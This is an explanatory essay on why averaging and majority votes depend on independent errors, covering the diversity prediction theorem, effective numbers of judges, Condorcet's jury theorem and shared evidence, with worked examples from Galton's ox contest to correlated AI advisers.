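# Independence of errors, the diversity prediction theorem and correlated AI mistakes

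## Errors, crowds and what independence means

When several people judge the same thing separately, their combined judgement is often closer to the truth than most of the individual judgements. The usual explanation is that people make different mistakes, and those in opposite directions cancel. This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake gives no information about another's. If people all make the same mistake because they read the same report or consulted the same computer program, their errors don't cancel, and combining a thousand opinions may be little more accurate than relying on one.

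The standard example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote on it what they thought a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton, who described the contest in *Vox Populi* (1907), borrowed the cards afterwards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and put the other 787 in order. The middle guess, or median, was 1,207 pounds, 0.8 percent above the ox's dressed weight of 1,198 pounds. Many single guesses were much further out, with a quarter below 1,162 pounds and another quarter above 1,236.

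Both headline figures are slightly off. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) uses the original worksheets to correct the median to 1,208 pounds and the true weight to 1,197. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197, so it had no error. One entrant guessed the right weight, 352 guessed too low and 434 guessed too high. The low guesses missed by more on average, so their errors cancelled out those of the more numerous high guesses.

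This is less impressive than it looks, at least for the median. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that a median beats half of the guesses by arithmetic alone, because if the truth lies above it, every guess below it is further away. Galton's median did better than that, since only about one entrant in ten came closer. But it was one contest, and people retell the contests that went well. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 sets of forecasts from a long-running American survey of professional economists. The average forecast beat every member of the panel in under 2 percent of cases, and beat most members in under 70 percent. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors scattered evenly around the truth, the average beat most members practically every time. A plausible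 explanation for the gap is that real economists tend to miss in the same direction at the same time.

### Error, bias, noise and correlation

An error is the difference between a judgement and the truth or, for a yes/no question, a wrong answer. Numerical errors have two parts, bias and noise, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony explain in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a 2021 McKinsey Quarterly interview. In Sibony's example, nearly everyone underestimates how long a kitchen renovation will take. The average shortfall is the bias, and the scatter among the estimates is the noise. Averaging more judgements can reduce the noise, which varies unpredictably from one judgement to the next, but not the bias, which repeats in the same direction.

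Suppose that three builders each estimate how many weeks four kitchens will take. These are their errors in weeks, with a minus sign where the estimate was too short:

| Kitchen | Builder A | Builder B | Builder C | Average of A and B | Average of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

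Every builder has a bias of minus two weeks, and the error in each estimate is one week above or below that. A and B always make the same error, so their error correlation, written ρ (rho), is 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaging their estimates gains nothing. The correlation between A's and C's errors is 0. Whether A is three weeks short or one week short, C is equally likely to be either, and averaging their estimates cancels the noise completely on two of the four kitchens.

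The average of A and C is still two weeks short. Correlation describes how errors vary together around their own averages, so a ρ of 0 does not rule out a bias that everybody has. It is also a slightly weaker condition than independence, because it rules out only a linear relation between the errors. A and C satisfy both conditions. For yes/no questions, ρ is likewise high when two judges get the same questions wrong.

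### Independent errors, different opinions, different people

The phrase "wisdom of crowds" owes its popularity to the journalist James Surowiecki, in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), who set four conditions for a wise crowd:

- diversity of opinion: each member has some private information, even if it is only an odd reading of known facts;
- independence: members do not take their opinions from the people around them;
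- decentralisation: members can specialise and draw on local knowledge;
- aggregation: some mechanism turns the separate judgements into a collective one.

On this account, each guess consists of information plus error, and when the errors cancel, the information is left. Independence matters because it keeps people's mistakes from becoming correlated and makes people more likely to bring something new. Surowiecki goes too far when he argues that even biased and irrational members do a group no harm so long as they are independent. Builders A and C are independent, but both are too optimistic, so their average is too optimistic as well.

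In *Mobbed up*, a review of the book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2004) objected that the conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. Some groups do best when their error-prone members keep quiet and follow the people who know. A crowd that satisfies every condition can still do very badly if it knows nothing about the question. Galton's entrants could estimate the weight of an ox, but their median guess at the number of atoms in it would have been worth little. Sunstein asked fellow law professors for the weight of the fuel on a space shuttle, and their average was nowhere near the correct 4.6 million pounds. A reliable average needs guesses that are better than random and do not all err in the same direction.

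Disagreement is easy to confuse with independence of errors, but a spread of opinions does not by itself show whether the errors are independent. Reia and Fontanari recall the anchoring effect: if someone mentions the number 400 in passing to one group about to guess how many candies are in a jar, and 800 to another, the two groups arrive at very different collective guesses. Opinions within each group may still range widely, but they share a bias that averaging cannot remove. Disagreement does have a precise link to accuracy, which the diversity prediction theorem describes.

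Social diversity does not guarantee independent errors. Twelve jurors of different ages, trades and backgrounds who all believe the same lying witness will all be wrong. The Plymouth crowd may have been the reverse case. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied to Galton that the great majority of entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers and other cattle men, whose work included judging the meat on a live animal. If so, a socially narrow group produced an excellent estimate because its members knew cattle and, as far as anyone can tell, mostly filled in their cards on their own. A mixed group has an advantage when its members bring different information or make different mistakes, but not merely because it is mixed. Sunstein remarks, for example, that adding members of the Flat Earth Society would not have improved NASA's judgement of shuttle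 safety.

### Agreement without a shared flaw

People who never meet can still make the same mistakes. A secret ballot stops one voter from swaying another, but it doesn't remove causes that affect all the voters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. They may have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same overheated room. If one voter gets the answer wrong, that is some evidence that the witnesses were misleading, which makes it more likely that the others got it wrong too.

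Frequent agreement does not prove that people share a flaw either. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) observe in *Independent Opinions?* that the opinions of good jurors ought to be correlated. If a competent juror thinks the defendant guilty, the defendant probably is guilty, and a second competent juror will probably say so as well. This correlation is desirable because it comes from the truth. The useful requirement is therefore conditional independence, which means that once the relevant facts are fixed, one juror's opinion gives no further information about another's.

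Deciding which facts to hold fixed is harder. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. Even if you already know that the defendant is innocent, one vote to acquit is then some evidence that the sun is out, and so that the next juror will acquit too. For the votes to be independent, you have to hold fixed the weather as well as the truth, and in general every cause that affects more than one juror.

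Question difficulty is the common cause that most often confuses comparisons between judges. Suppose two judges answer a long list of yes/no questions, half of them easy and half hard. Each is right 95 percent of the time on the easy ones and 60 percent on the hard ones, and within each half their mistakes are independent. Overall, each is right 77.5 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent across the whole list, they would agree on about 65 percent of the questions and be wrong together on about 5 percent. Instead they agree on about 71 percent and are wrong together on about 8 percent. The mixture of easy and hard questions accounts for the whole excess, without either judge influencing the other.

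An independence baseline is the amount of agreement to expect from judges who err independently, given stated facts such as their accuracy or the difficulty of the questions. A report that two judges "agree more than chance" means little unless the reader knows which facts were used to calculate the baseline.

Even with this explanation, the two judges are still wrong together on 8 percent of the questions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that shared evidence can also mislead, making each person more likely to be wrong than right in some situations. Adding more people who look at the same evidence does not help then.

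### What happens to the judgements

Many institutions depend on people judging separately, and they work less well when those judgements share a source. If all twelve jurors formed their view from one newspaper story, the court has in effect heard from a single juror. A second medical opinion catches little when the second doctor starts from the first doctor's conclusion. Kahneman describes the same fault in the McKinsey Quarterly interview, where he says that companies hold case conferences to compare views, but one person has prepared the case and everyone else converges on it. Peer reviewers who learned the same faulty method will approve the same faulty paper. An auditor who values a company's assets with the company's own model will reproduce its errors. Surowiecki describes fund managers who copy one another because they could lose their jobs over an unusual strategy, and whose trades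 therefore add no new information to prices.

How much harm a shared mistake does also depends on what people do with the judgements. Sometimes they average them into one estimate, as with the ox or an economic forecast. Averaging tends to cancel noise but leaves bias in place. The choice of average makes some difference. Dietrich and List note that if a few entrants had written zero or a million pounds on their cards, the mean would have moved but the median would not. Neither average protects against error when most of the guesses are wrong in the same direction.

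In other settings people count judgements as votes. A jury or panel that decides by majority still reaches the right decision when only a minority of its members are wrong, so the danger is that most of them will be wrong about the same case. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, is the classic account of when majorities can be trusted.

Often, though, people act on their own judgements without combining them, as when doctors treat their own patients or banks approve their own loans. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have one patient with the same puzzling symptoms, and each doctor has a 5 percent chance of choosing the wrong treatment. If their errors are independent, about 50 patients get the wrong treatment, and the number will rarely fall below 30 or rise above 70. Now suppose that all the doctors follow one source, which also has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about these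 symptoms. The expected number of badly treated patients is still 50, but there is a 95 percent chance that none are treated badly and a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 are. Average accuracy is the same either way, so it can't show the risk of a joint failure, in which every judge gets the same case wrong.

A common adviser is a source that many people consult on the same kind of question. Textbooks, newspapers and famous experts have long been common advisers. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the limiting case: if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than the leader. A single AI model can advise far more people, in more institutions, than any human expert could, and it may well be more accurate than most experts. Sibony argues in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that algorithms eliminate noise, because a fixed program isn't affected by mood and gives everyone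 the same judgement, though it may bring in a systematic bias from the human judgements behind it. Users of such a model would gain from its accuracy but lose some of the variety in their mistakes that used to protect them as a group. When many people and institutions take advice from one AI model, or from several models that err alike, under what conditions do they judge better than they would have separately, and how bad is it when the common adviser is wrong?

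## How averaging cancels errors: the diversity prediction theorem

Disagreement and accuracy are linked by an exact equation. For any set of numerical guesses at one quantity,

crowd error = average individual error − prediction diversity

All three terms are squared distances. Crowd error is the squared error of the group's mean guess. Average individual error is the mean of the members' squared errors, and prediction diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Squaring makes misses above and below the truth both count as positive. It also gives large misses extra weight, so a miss of 20 counts as much as four misses of 10.

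Suppose that the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 95, 110 and 135, so that their mean guess is 105.

| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the mean (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 625 |
| 95 | 25 | 100 |
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 135 | 1,225 | 900 |
| Average | 437.5 | 412.5 |

The mean misses by 5, so the crowd error is 25, which is 437.5 minus 412.5.

To see why this always works, call the truth θ, the guess of person i sᵢ, and the mean guess c.

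1. Split each person's error into two steps, from the guess to the mean and from the mean to the truth: sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).
2. Square both sides: (sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(c − θ)(sᵢ − c).
3. Average over everyone. The left side becomes the average individual error. On the right, the first term becomes the diversity, and the second is the crowd error, which is the same for each person. The last term vanishes, because the distances of the guesses above and below their own mean add up to zero.
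4. What remains is average error = diversity + crowd error. Subtract the diversity from both sides.

The mathematician Álvaro Romaniega notes in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) that the diversity prediction theorem is Pythagoras' theorem with one dimension for each guesser.

In machine learning, the equation dates to 1995, when Krogh and Vedelsby derived it for groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the diversity term "ambiguity" and noted that you can calculate it without knowing the truth. Since crowd error can't be negative, the average error is always at least as large as the diversity. If guesses differ widely, some of them must therefore be far from the truth, but guesses that agree closely may still all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby applied this by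 training five networks on the examples the networks disagreed about most, and the networks learned faster than they did from random examples.

The social scientist Scott Page gave the theorem its present name and a much wider audience in *The Difference* (2007). Page's lecture slides *Leveraging Diversity* apply it to Galton's ox-weighing contest, where the average squared error was 2,956.0, the diversity 2,955.4 and the crowd's squared error 0.6. A typical entrant was off by about 54 pounds, but nearly all of that error came from disagreement among the guesses, which averaging cancelled.

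### When everybody copies one adviser

Now let the same four people consult an adviser who says 110. They can ignore the advice, move halfway towards it or copy it.

| Response to the advice | Guesses | Average error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 80, 95, 110, 135 | 437.5 | 412.5 | 25 |
| Move halfway | 95, 102.5, 110, 122.5 | 159.4 | 103.1 | 56.3 |
| Copy it | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

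Copying cuts the average error by more than three quarters but quadruples the crowd error. The person who said 95 becomes less accurate here, but the crowd error can rise even when copying makes every member more accurate. If the original guesses had been 80, 85, 120 and 125, copying the adviser would have moved all four people closer to the truth and raised the crowd error from 6.25 to 100.

Once everyone copies the adviser, the crowd error equals the adviser's squared error. In the example, an adviser who is off by less than 5 improves both the average member and the mean. One who is off by between 5 and about 21 improves the average member but makes the mean worse. An organisation that checked only the accuracy of individual employees would record the second adviser as a success.

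The same thing can happen when only one member improves. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) describes five networks estimating a quantity whose true value is 4. One network's estimate is too high, at 8, but the average of all five is too low, at 3. Correcting that network's estimate to 4 lowers the average to 2.2, further from the true value, because its error had partly offset the errors of the others.

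### What the theorem does not prove

The equation holds for any set of numbers. If you used four house numbers as guesses at the weight of an ox, the squared error of their mean would still be no larger than their average squared error. Critics rightly object that the theorem is a tautology, with nothing in it about how people form opinions or whether they know anything. The equation holds for copied guesses as well as independent ones, so satisfying it is not evidence that a crowd's guesses are independent. It also doesn't guarantee that the mean will beat the crowd's best member. In the worked example, the mean only ties with the person who said 95.

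A more practical mistake is to assume that a group can increase its diversity without changing anything else. If the four guesses are spread out to 60, 95, 110 and 155, diversity rises by 750, from 412.5 to 1,162.5, but the average error also rises by 750, so the crowd error stays at 25. If instead only the highest of the original guesses changes, from 135 to 195, diversity rises to nearly five times its original value, but the mean moves to 120 and the crowd error rises from 25 to 400.

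Romaniega's main objection is that average error and diversity both depend on the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other, and the crowd's error could rise or fall as a result. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it "a mathematical fact that diversity matters just as much" as accurate models in collective prediction. This describes the equation fairly, since a one-unit change in either term changes the crowd's error by the same amount. But it is misleading as advice, because a manager generally can't increase diversity without also changing the average error.

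Krogh and Vedelsby ran into the problem when they tried to make five networks' predictions differ by withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each. Each network had less to learn from, and the group's error was no lower than when they withheld nothing. In their other experiments, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes didn't.

Romaniega also points out a mistake by Page, who said in a University of Michigan lecture that a large collective error requires a large average error and small diversity. The second requirement is wrong, because the group with the guess of 195 is very diverse and its mean is still 20 off. A large crowd error requires an average error much larger than the diversity, however large the diversity is. Page is more careful in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, which Romaniega quotes. There he says that, when picking three students to make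 a joint prediction, choosing the most diverse three makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate three. He is right that the best group is the one whose diversity comes closest to its average error, but you can find this group only if you already know the truth or have a record of similar predictions.

Romaniega goes too far in stating that an increase in diversity never lowers the average error, which is the maximum possible crowd error. Suppose the true value is 100, and four people who all guessed 125 change their guesses to 80, 80, 120 and 120. Diversity rises from 0 to 400, the average error falls from 625 to 400, and the crowd error falls from 625 to 0. The claim is true only of increases that raise diversity above the old average error.

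The theorem still shows that if you have several estimates and don't know which is best, the squared error of their mean is never larger than the average squared error from picking one at random. If the members of two groups are equally accurate, the more diverse group has the smaller crowd error, by exactly the difference in diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby said from the start that more disagreement helps provided that individual errors do not rise.

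A combination can also do better than its best member, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Page's example is the contest in which Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its film recommendation system by 10 percent. Two entries combined good models that made different mistakes. An early one, by the team BellKor, used 107 models. The best of them improved the system by 6.8 percent, and the combination improved it by 8.4 percent. The winning entry, by an enlarged team, had a best single model at 8.4 percent and a combination at 10.1 percent.

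### Where independence comes in

The theorem describes one set of guesses at one quantity. Independence matters for how well a group can expect to do over many questions of the same kind. There the useful quantities are:

- B, the average bias of the judges;
- V, the average variance of their noise, meaning the average squared size of the noise;
- C, the average covariance between two judges, meaning the average product of their noise on the same question. It is positive when they tend to stray in the same direction together.

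Over many questions, the average squared error of the mean guess equals its squared bias plus the variance of its noise. The bias of the mean is B. Its noise is the sum of the n judges' noise divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n squared terms, which average V, and n(n − 1) products of different judges' noise, which average C. All of them are divided by n², so

expected crowd error = B² + V/n + C(n − 1)/n

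Brown and colleagues credit this formula to Ueda and Nakano (1996), but an equivalent one appears in Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. Spreading money over many shares removes the risk specific to each company but not the risk that they all fall together.

As the group grows, individual noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of judges, but shared noise doesn't, because its multiplier, (n − 1)/n, approaches 1. If the errors are independent, C is zero and only bias remains in a very large group.

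We can check this with the builders who underestimated kitchen renovations by two weeks on average. Each has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1. Builders A and C have a covariance of 0, so the expected squared error of their average is 4 + 1/2 = 4.5. Builders A and B always make the same error, so their covariance is 1 and the expected squared error is 4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5, the same as for one builder.

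*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a paper on groups of AI forecasters, shows that for n forecasters with the same bias and the same noise variance σ², the expected crowd error is squared bias plus variance minus expected diversity. If every pair has the same error correlation ρ, the expected diversity is σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n, which does not depend on the shared bias. Greater correlation therefore means less disagreement and a worse average, even though each forecaster is as accurate as before.

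Diversity is harder to interpret when the judges have different biases. Brown and colleagues show that the average error and the diversity both include the judges' average variance plus the spread of their biases around the group's bias. This shared amount cancels when you subtract the diversity from the average error. A group of extreme optimists and extreme pessimists can therefore have very high diversity without having a more accurate mean than a group of moderates.

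### How many independent judges a correlated group is worth

Keep the assumption that every judge has noise of variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Their covariance is then ρσ², and the variance of the group's mean is

σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

A group of m independent judges would have a mean with variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) takes the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 version. Pollsters need it because people from the same street tend to give similar answers.

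As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it:

| Judges (n) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.17 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 2.46 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.91 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | none | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between judges' errors makes a thousand judges worth fewer than ten independent ones. If a single judge's noise is typically about 20 units, averaging a thousand independent judges reduces it to 0.6 units, but at ρ = 0.1 it only falls to 6.4. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For AI models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*,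 put ten judges at about 3.5 independent ones, and Kohli put nine at about two.

The ceiling applies to adding more judges of the same sort. If five of ten people repeat one newspaper's estimate, the other five repeat another's, and the two newspapers err independently, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.44. The formula then gives an effective number of exactly 2, matching the two independent sources. An eleventh person who repeats either paper adds almost nothing, but one who repeats a third, independent paper raises the effective number to about 2.4 in a plain average, or to 3 if each newspaper gets equal weight.

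The effective number measures how much noise an average removes, but it doesn't account for bias. Hossain and colleagues add that an effective number of 3.5 doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

### Other ways of measuring error

Everything so far depends on squaring the errors, which is a choice, as critics of the theorem rightly point out. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 101 and 125, for an average of 113.

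| Penalty for a miss | Average penalty of the two people | Penalty of their average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the miss | 313 | 169 |
| Size of the miss | 13 | 13 |
| Square root of the miss | 3 | 3.6 |

With the square root as the penalty, averaging can make things worse. Averaging can't do worse than the average member if the penalty is convex, meaning that each further unit of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. The square root isn't convex, because each further unit adds less, so a near miss is penalized almost as heavily as a wild one. Such penalties can arise in practice. A machine part that is slightly too big may be as useless as one that is much too big, and then averaging a correct measurement with a wrong one gives a result as useless as the wrong one.

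When error is measured as the distance from the truth, averaging helps only if the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. If the first person had guessed 99, the average guess would have been 112, which misses by 12, while the individual guesses would have missed by 13 on average. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls having guesses on both sides "bracketing" and reports experiments in which people commonly failed to see its benefit, believing that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average judge.

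*The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* notes that independent errors make bracketing more likely. For two unbiased judges whose errors follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth half the time if ρ is 0, about 37 percent of the time if it is 0.4, and about 20 percent of the time if it is 0.8.

Subtracting diversity from the average individual error also gives the group's exact error under some measures other than squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that a matching equation for a group exists whenever a single model's expected error splits into separate bias and variance terms. The proof treats the group's members as the possible outcomes of a random draw, so their variance is the group's diversity. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) relies on this result for AI forecasters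 because the result covers the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident wrong forecasts.

However, the kind of average has to suit the measure of error. For the logarithmic score, it is a geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. If two forecasters put the chance of rain at 60 and 90 percent, their combined forecast is 79 percent, and it beats the forecasters' average score by the same amount whether or not it rains. The ordinary mean of 75 percent also beats their average score, but the size of the gain depends on whether it rains.

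The theorem is hardest to apply to yes/no answers, because all wrong answers are equally wrong and there is nothing halfway between guilty and not guilty. Brown and colleagues observed in 2005 that researchers had no agreed definition of diversity for such answers.

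## Majority votes when voters make the same mistakes

On a yes/no question, a group can count votes and follow the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when this makes a group more reliable than its members. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that:

- the question has two possible answers, one of them correct;
- every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer;
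- p is greater than one half;
- the votes are independent.

Under these assumptions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows. The chance that exactly k of n voters are right is C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the accuracy of the majority:

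| Voters | p = 0.4 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |

Voters who barely beat a coin toss need large numbers. At p = 0.51, it takes about 10,000 of them to reach 98 percent.

Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members changes the result only if the majority leads by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. When a group grows from one voter to three and each is right with probability p = 0.6, the newcomers correct a wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.6² = 14.4 percent and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4² = 9.6 percent. Accuracy rises by 4.8 points, to 64.8 percent. At any group size, the ratio of corrections to reversals is p to 1 − p, so adding voters helps when p is above one half. On a question with a plausible wrong answer, p can easily fall below one half. Reversals are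 then more common than corrections, so every pair of new voters makes the majority less accurate and the best group is a single person.

Unequal ability also weakens the theorem. *Jury Theorems* notes that a larger group can do worse if the new members are less competent than the old ones. If two people who are right 60 percent of the time join an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79 percent of the time.

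### Correlated votes and opinion leaders

Independence is the assumption that real voters violate most often. Ladha showed in 1992 that large majorities keep their advantage if the average correlation between votes, ρ, is small enough. In a large group, the variance of the share of correct votes approaches ρp(1 − p), where p is each voter's chance of being right. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, then guarantees that the majority beats a single voter if ρ is below ((p − 0.5)/p)². This rough threshold is about 0.03 for p = 0.6 and 0.14 for p = 0.8. Above it, the majority may still do better, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

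The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how the voters' mistakes coincide. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes a panel of three, shown as panel A below, whose errors are strongly correlated but whose majority is slightly more accurate than that of an independent panel. Panel B has the same individual accuracy (70 percent) and correlation (0.52).

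| Members who are right | Independent panel | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 44% | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| 0 | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority right | 78% | 80% | 60% |

Panel A does well because when its members err, either one is wrong and the other two outvote it, or all three are wrong and the third wrong vote doesn't change the result. But all three are wrong together in 20 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for the independent panel. For three doctors who each treat their own patients, panel A would be the worst of the three panels if they most need to avoid all being wrong together.

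Votes often become correlated because people follow a leader. In the model that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, which *Jury Theorems* describes as classical, each voter copies an opinion leader with fixed probability r and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. Suppose the leader is no more accurate than anyone else. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − r)p. In a large group, the majority reliably overrules the leader's mistake only if this probability is more than one half, so r must be below 1 − 1/(2p).

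For voters who are right 60 percent of the time, the limit on the probability of copying the leader is 1/6. If each voter copies the leader with probability 0.1, the majority of 101 voters is still right more than 90 percent of the time, and the majority of a much larger group is almost always right. If the probability is 0.3, the majority is right 68 percent of the time with 11 voters, 62 percent with 101, and 60 percent with 10,001, which is no better than the leader alone. Larger groups do worse here because a small group sometimes outvotes a mistaken leader by chance, and this becomes less likely as the group grows. The limit is always below one half, so if half the voters follow one leader, even very accurate voters can't reliably correct the leader's mistakes.

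### Voters who share the same evidence

Voters can make the same mistake without following a leader if they share misleading evidence. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, so every juror sees the same convincing but misleading clue. In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence.

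Dietrich and List suppose that each body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, the verdict the best possible reader would draw from it. Given the evidence, each juror independently has a better than even chance of reaching this verdict. One juror may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, while another takes it as a sign of guilt. Condorcet's reasoning applies to the ideal interpretation instead of the truth. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to reach the verdict that the evidence supports, and its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

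Suppose the evidence misleads in one case out of ten and each juror interprets it ideally 60 percent of the time. A single juror is then right in 58 percent of cases, a majority vote of 11 jurors in 70 percent, and a majority vote of 101 jurors in 88 percent. No jury, however large, can do better than 90 percent. A large jury divides about 60 to 40 for the wrong verdict when the evidence misleads and for the right one otherwise, so the vote count doesn't show in which cases the evidence was misleading.

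Adding voters stops helping when the new voters only interpret the same evidence again. Juries are like this because courts forbid jurors to investigate the case on their own. Condorcet's optimism would be more reasonable if each new member brought a separate piece of evidence. *Jury Theorems* gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient, but adds that something in the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable.

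Computers have the same problem when they repeat a test. Cryptography depends on very large prime numbers, and a widely used test wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four. Repeating it 64 times should cut the risk to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But in *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) point out that a stray memory error could make the program pass every number it checks. For a computer without error-correcting memory, they estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. After about 21 repetitions, the memory error is the larger danger, so reducing the risk much further requires better memory rather than more tests.

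Condorcet's theorem can allow for shared causes if the votes are independent once those causes are fixed, but then voters must be right more than half the time under every combination of causes. That is implausible, because some cases mislead most people. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, therefore weaken the requirement and conclude that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Their version, which *Jury Theorems* sets out, lets voters' accuracy vary from case to case. Any accuracy above one half must be at least as common as accuracy the same distance below it, so 70 percent, for example, must be at least as common as 30 percent.

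Suppose that voters are right 70 percent of the time on 70 percent of cases, 30 percent of the time on 20 percent of cases, and half the time on the remaining 10 percent. Their average accuracy is 60 percent, the same as in Condorcet's table. A majority of 11 voters is right 71 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right 75 percent of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise accuracy above 75 percent, because a very large group gets all the favourable cases right, all the misleading ones wrong and half of the neutral ones right. To do better, the group needs fewer misleading cases, which is why Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation. In Condorcet's version both seem unnecessary, because a large enough group will get the answer right without them.

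### What agreement is worth

If votes are independent and every voter has the same accuracy p, the probability that a majority is right depends only on its margin. Sasahara and colleagues show that a majority with a lead of d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). At p = 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right about 84 percent of the time, the same as a 2–0 majority. A 14–0 majority is right more than 99.99 percent of the time.

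The possibility of a shared flaw can reverse this, so that confidence falls as more people agree. Gunn and colleagues call such a flaw a hidden failure state and use the example of an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the offender from a row of people. They took their error rates from an earlier experiment, in which 52 percent of witnesses chose the right person when the offender was present, and 80 percent still chose somebody when the offender was absent. With six people in the row, the 80 percent rate gives an innocent suspect about a 13 percent chance of being picked.

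They then supposed that a small fraction of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or the staff give hints. In a biased parade each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, these rates give the following probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all agreeing | No biased parades | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
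|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 59% |

If 1 identity parade in 100 is biased, confidence in a unanimous identification peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only 1 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Honest witnesses make mistakes, so ten of them would rarely all agree. In a fair parade with a guilty suspect, all ten witnesses pick the suspect only about once in 700 parades. In a biased parade, this happens about once in three. Biased parades are rare, but as more witnesses all agree, a biased parade soon becomes the more likely explanation. A biased parade gives no information about guilt, so the probability of guilt falls back towards the original 50 percent.

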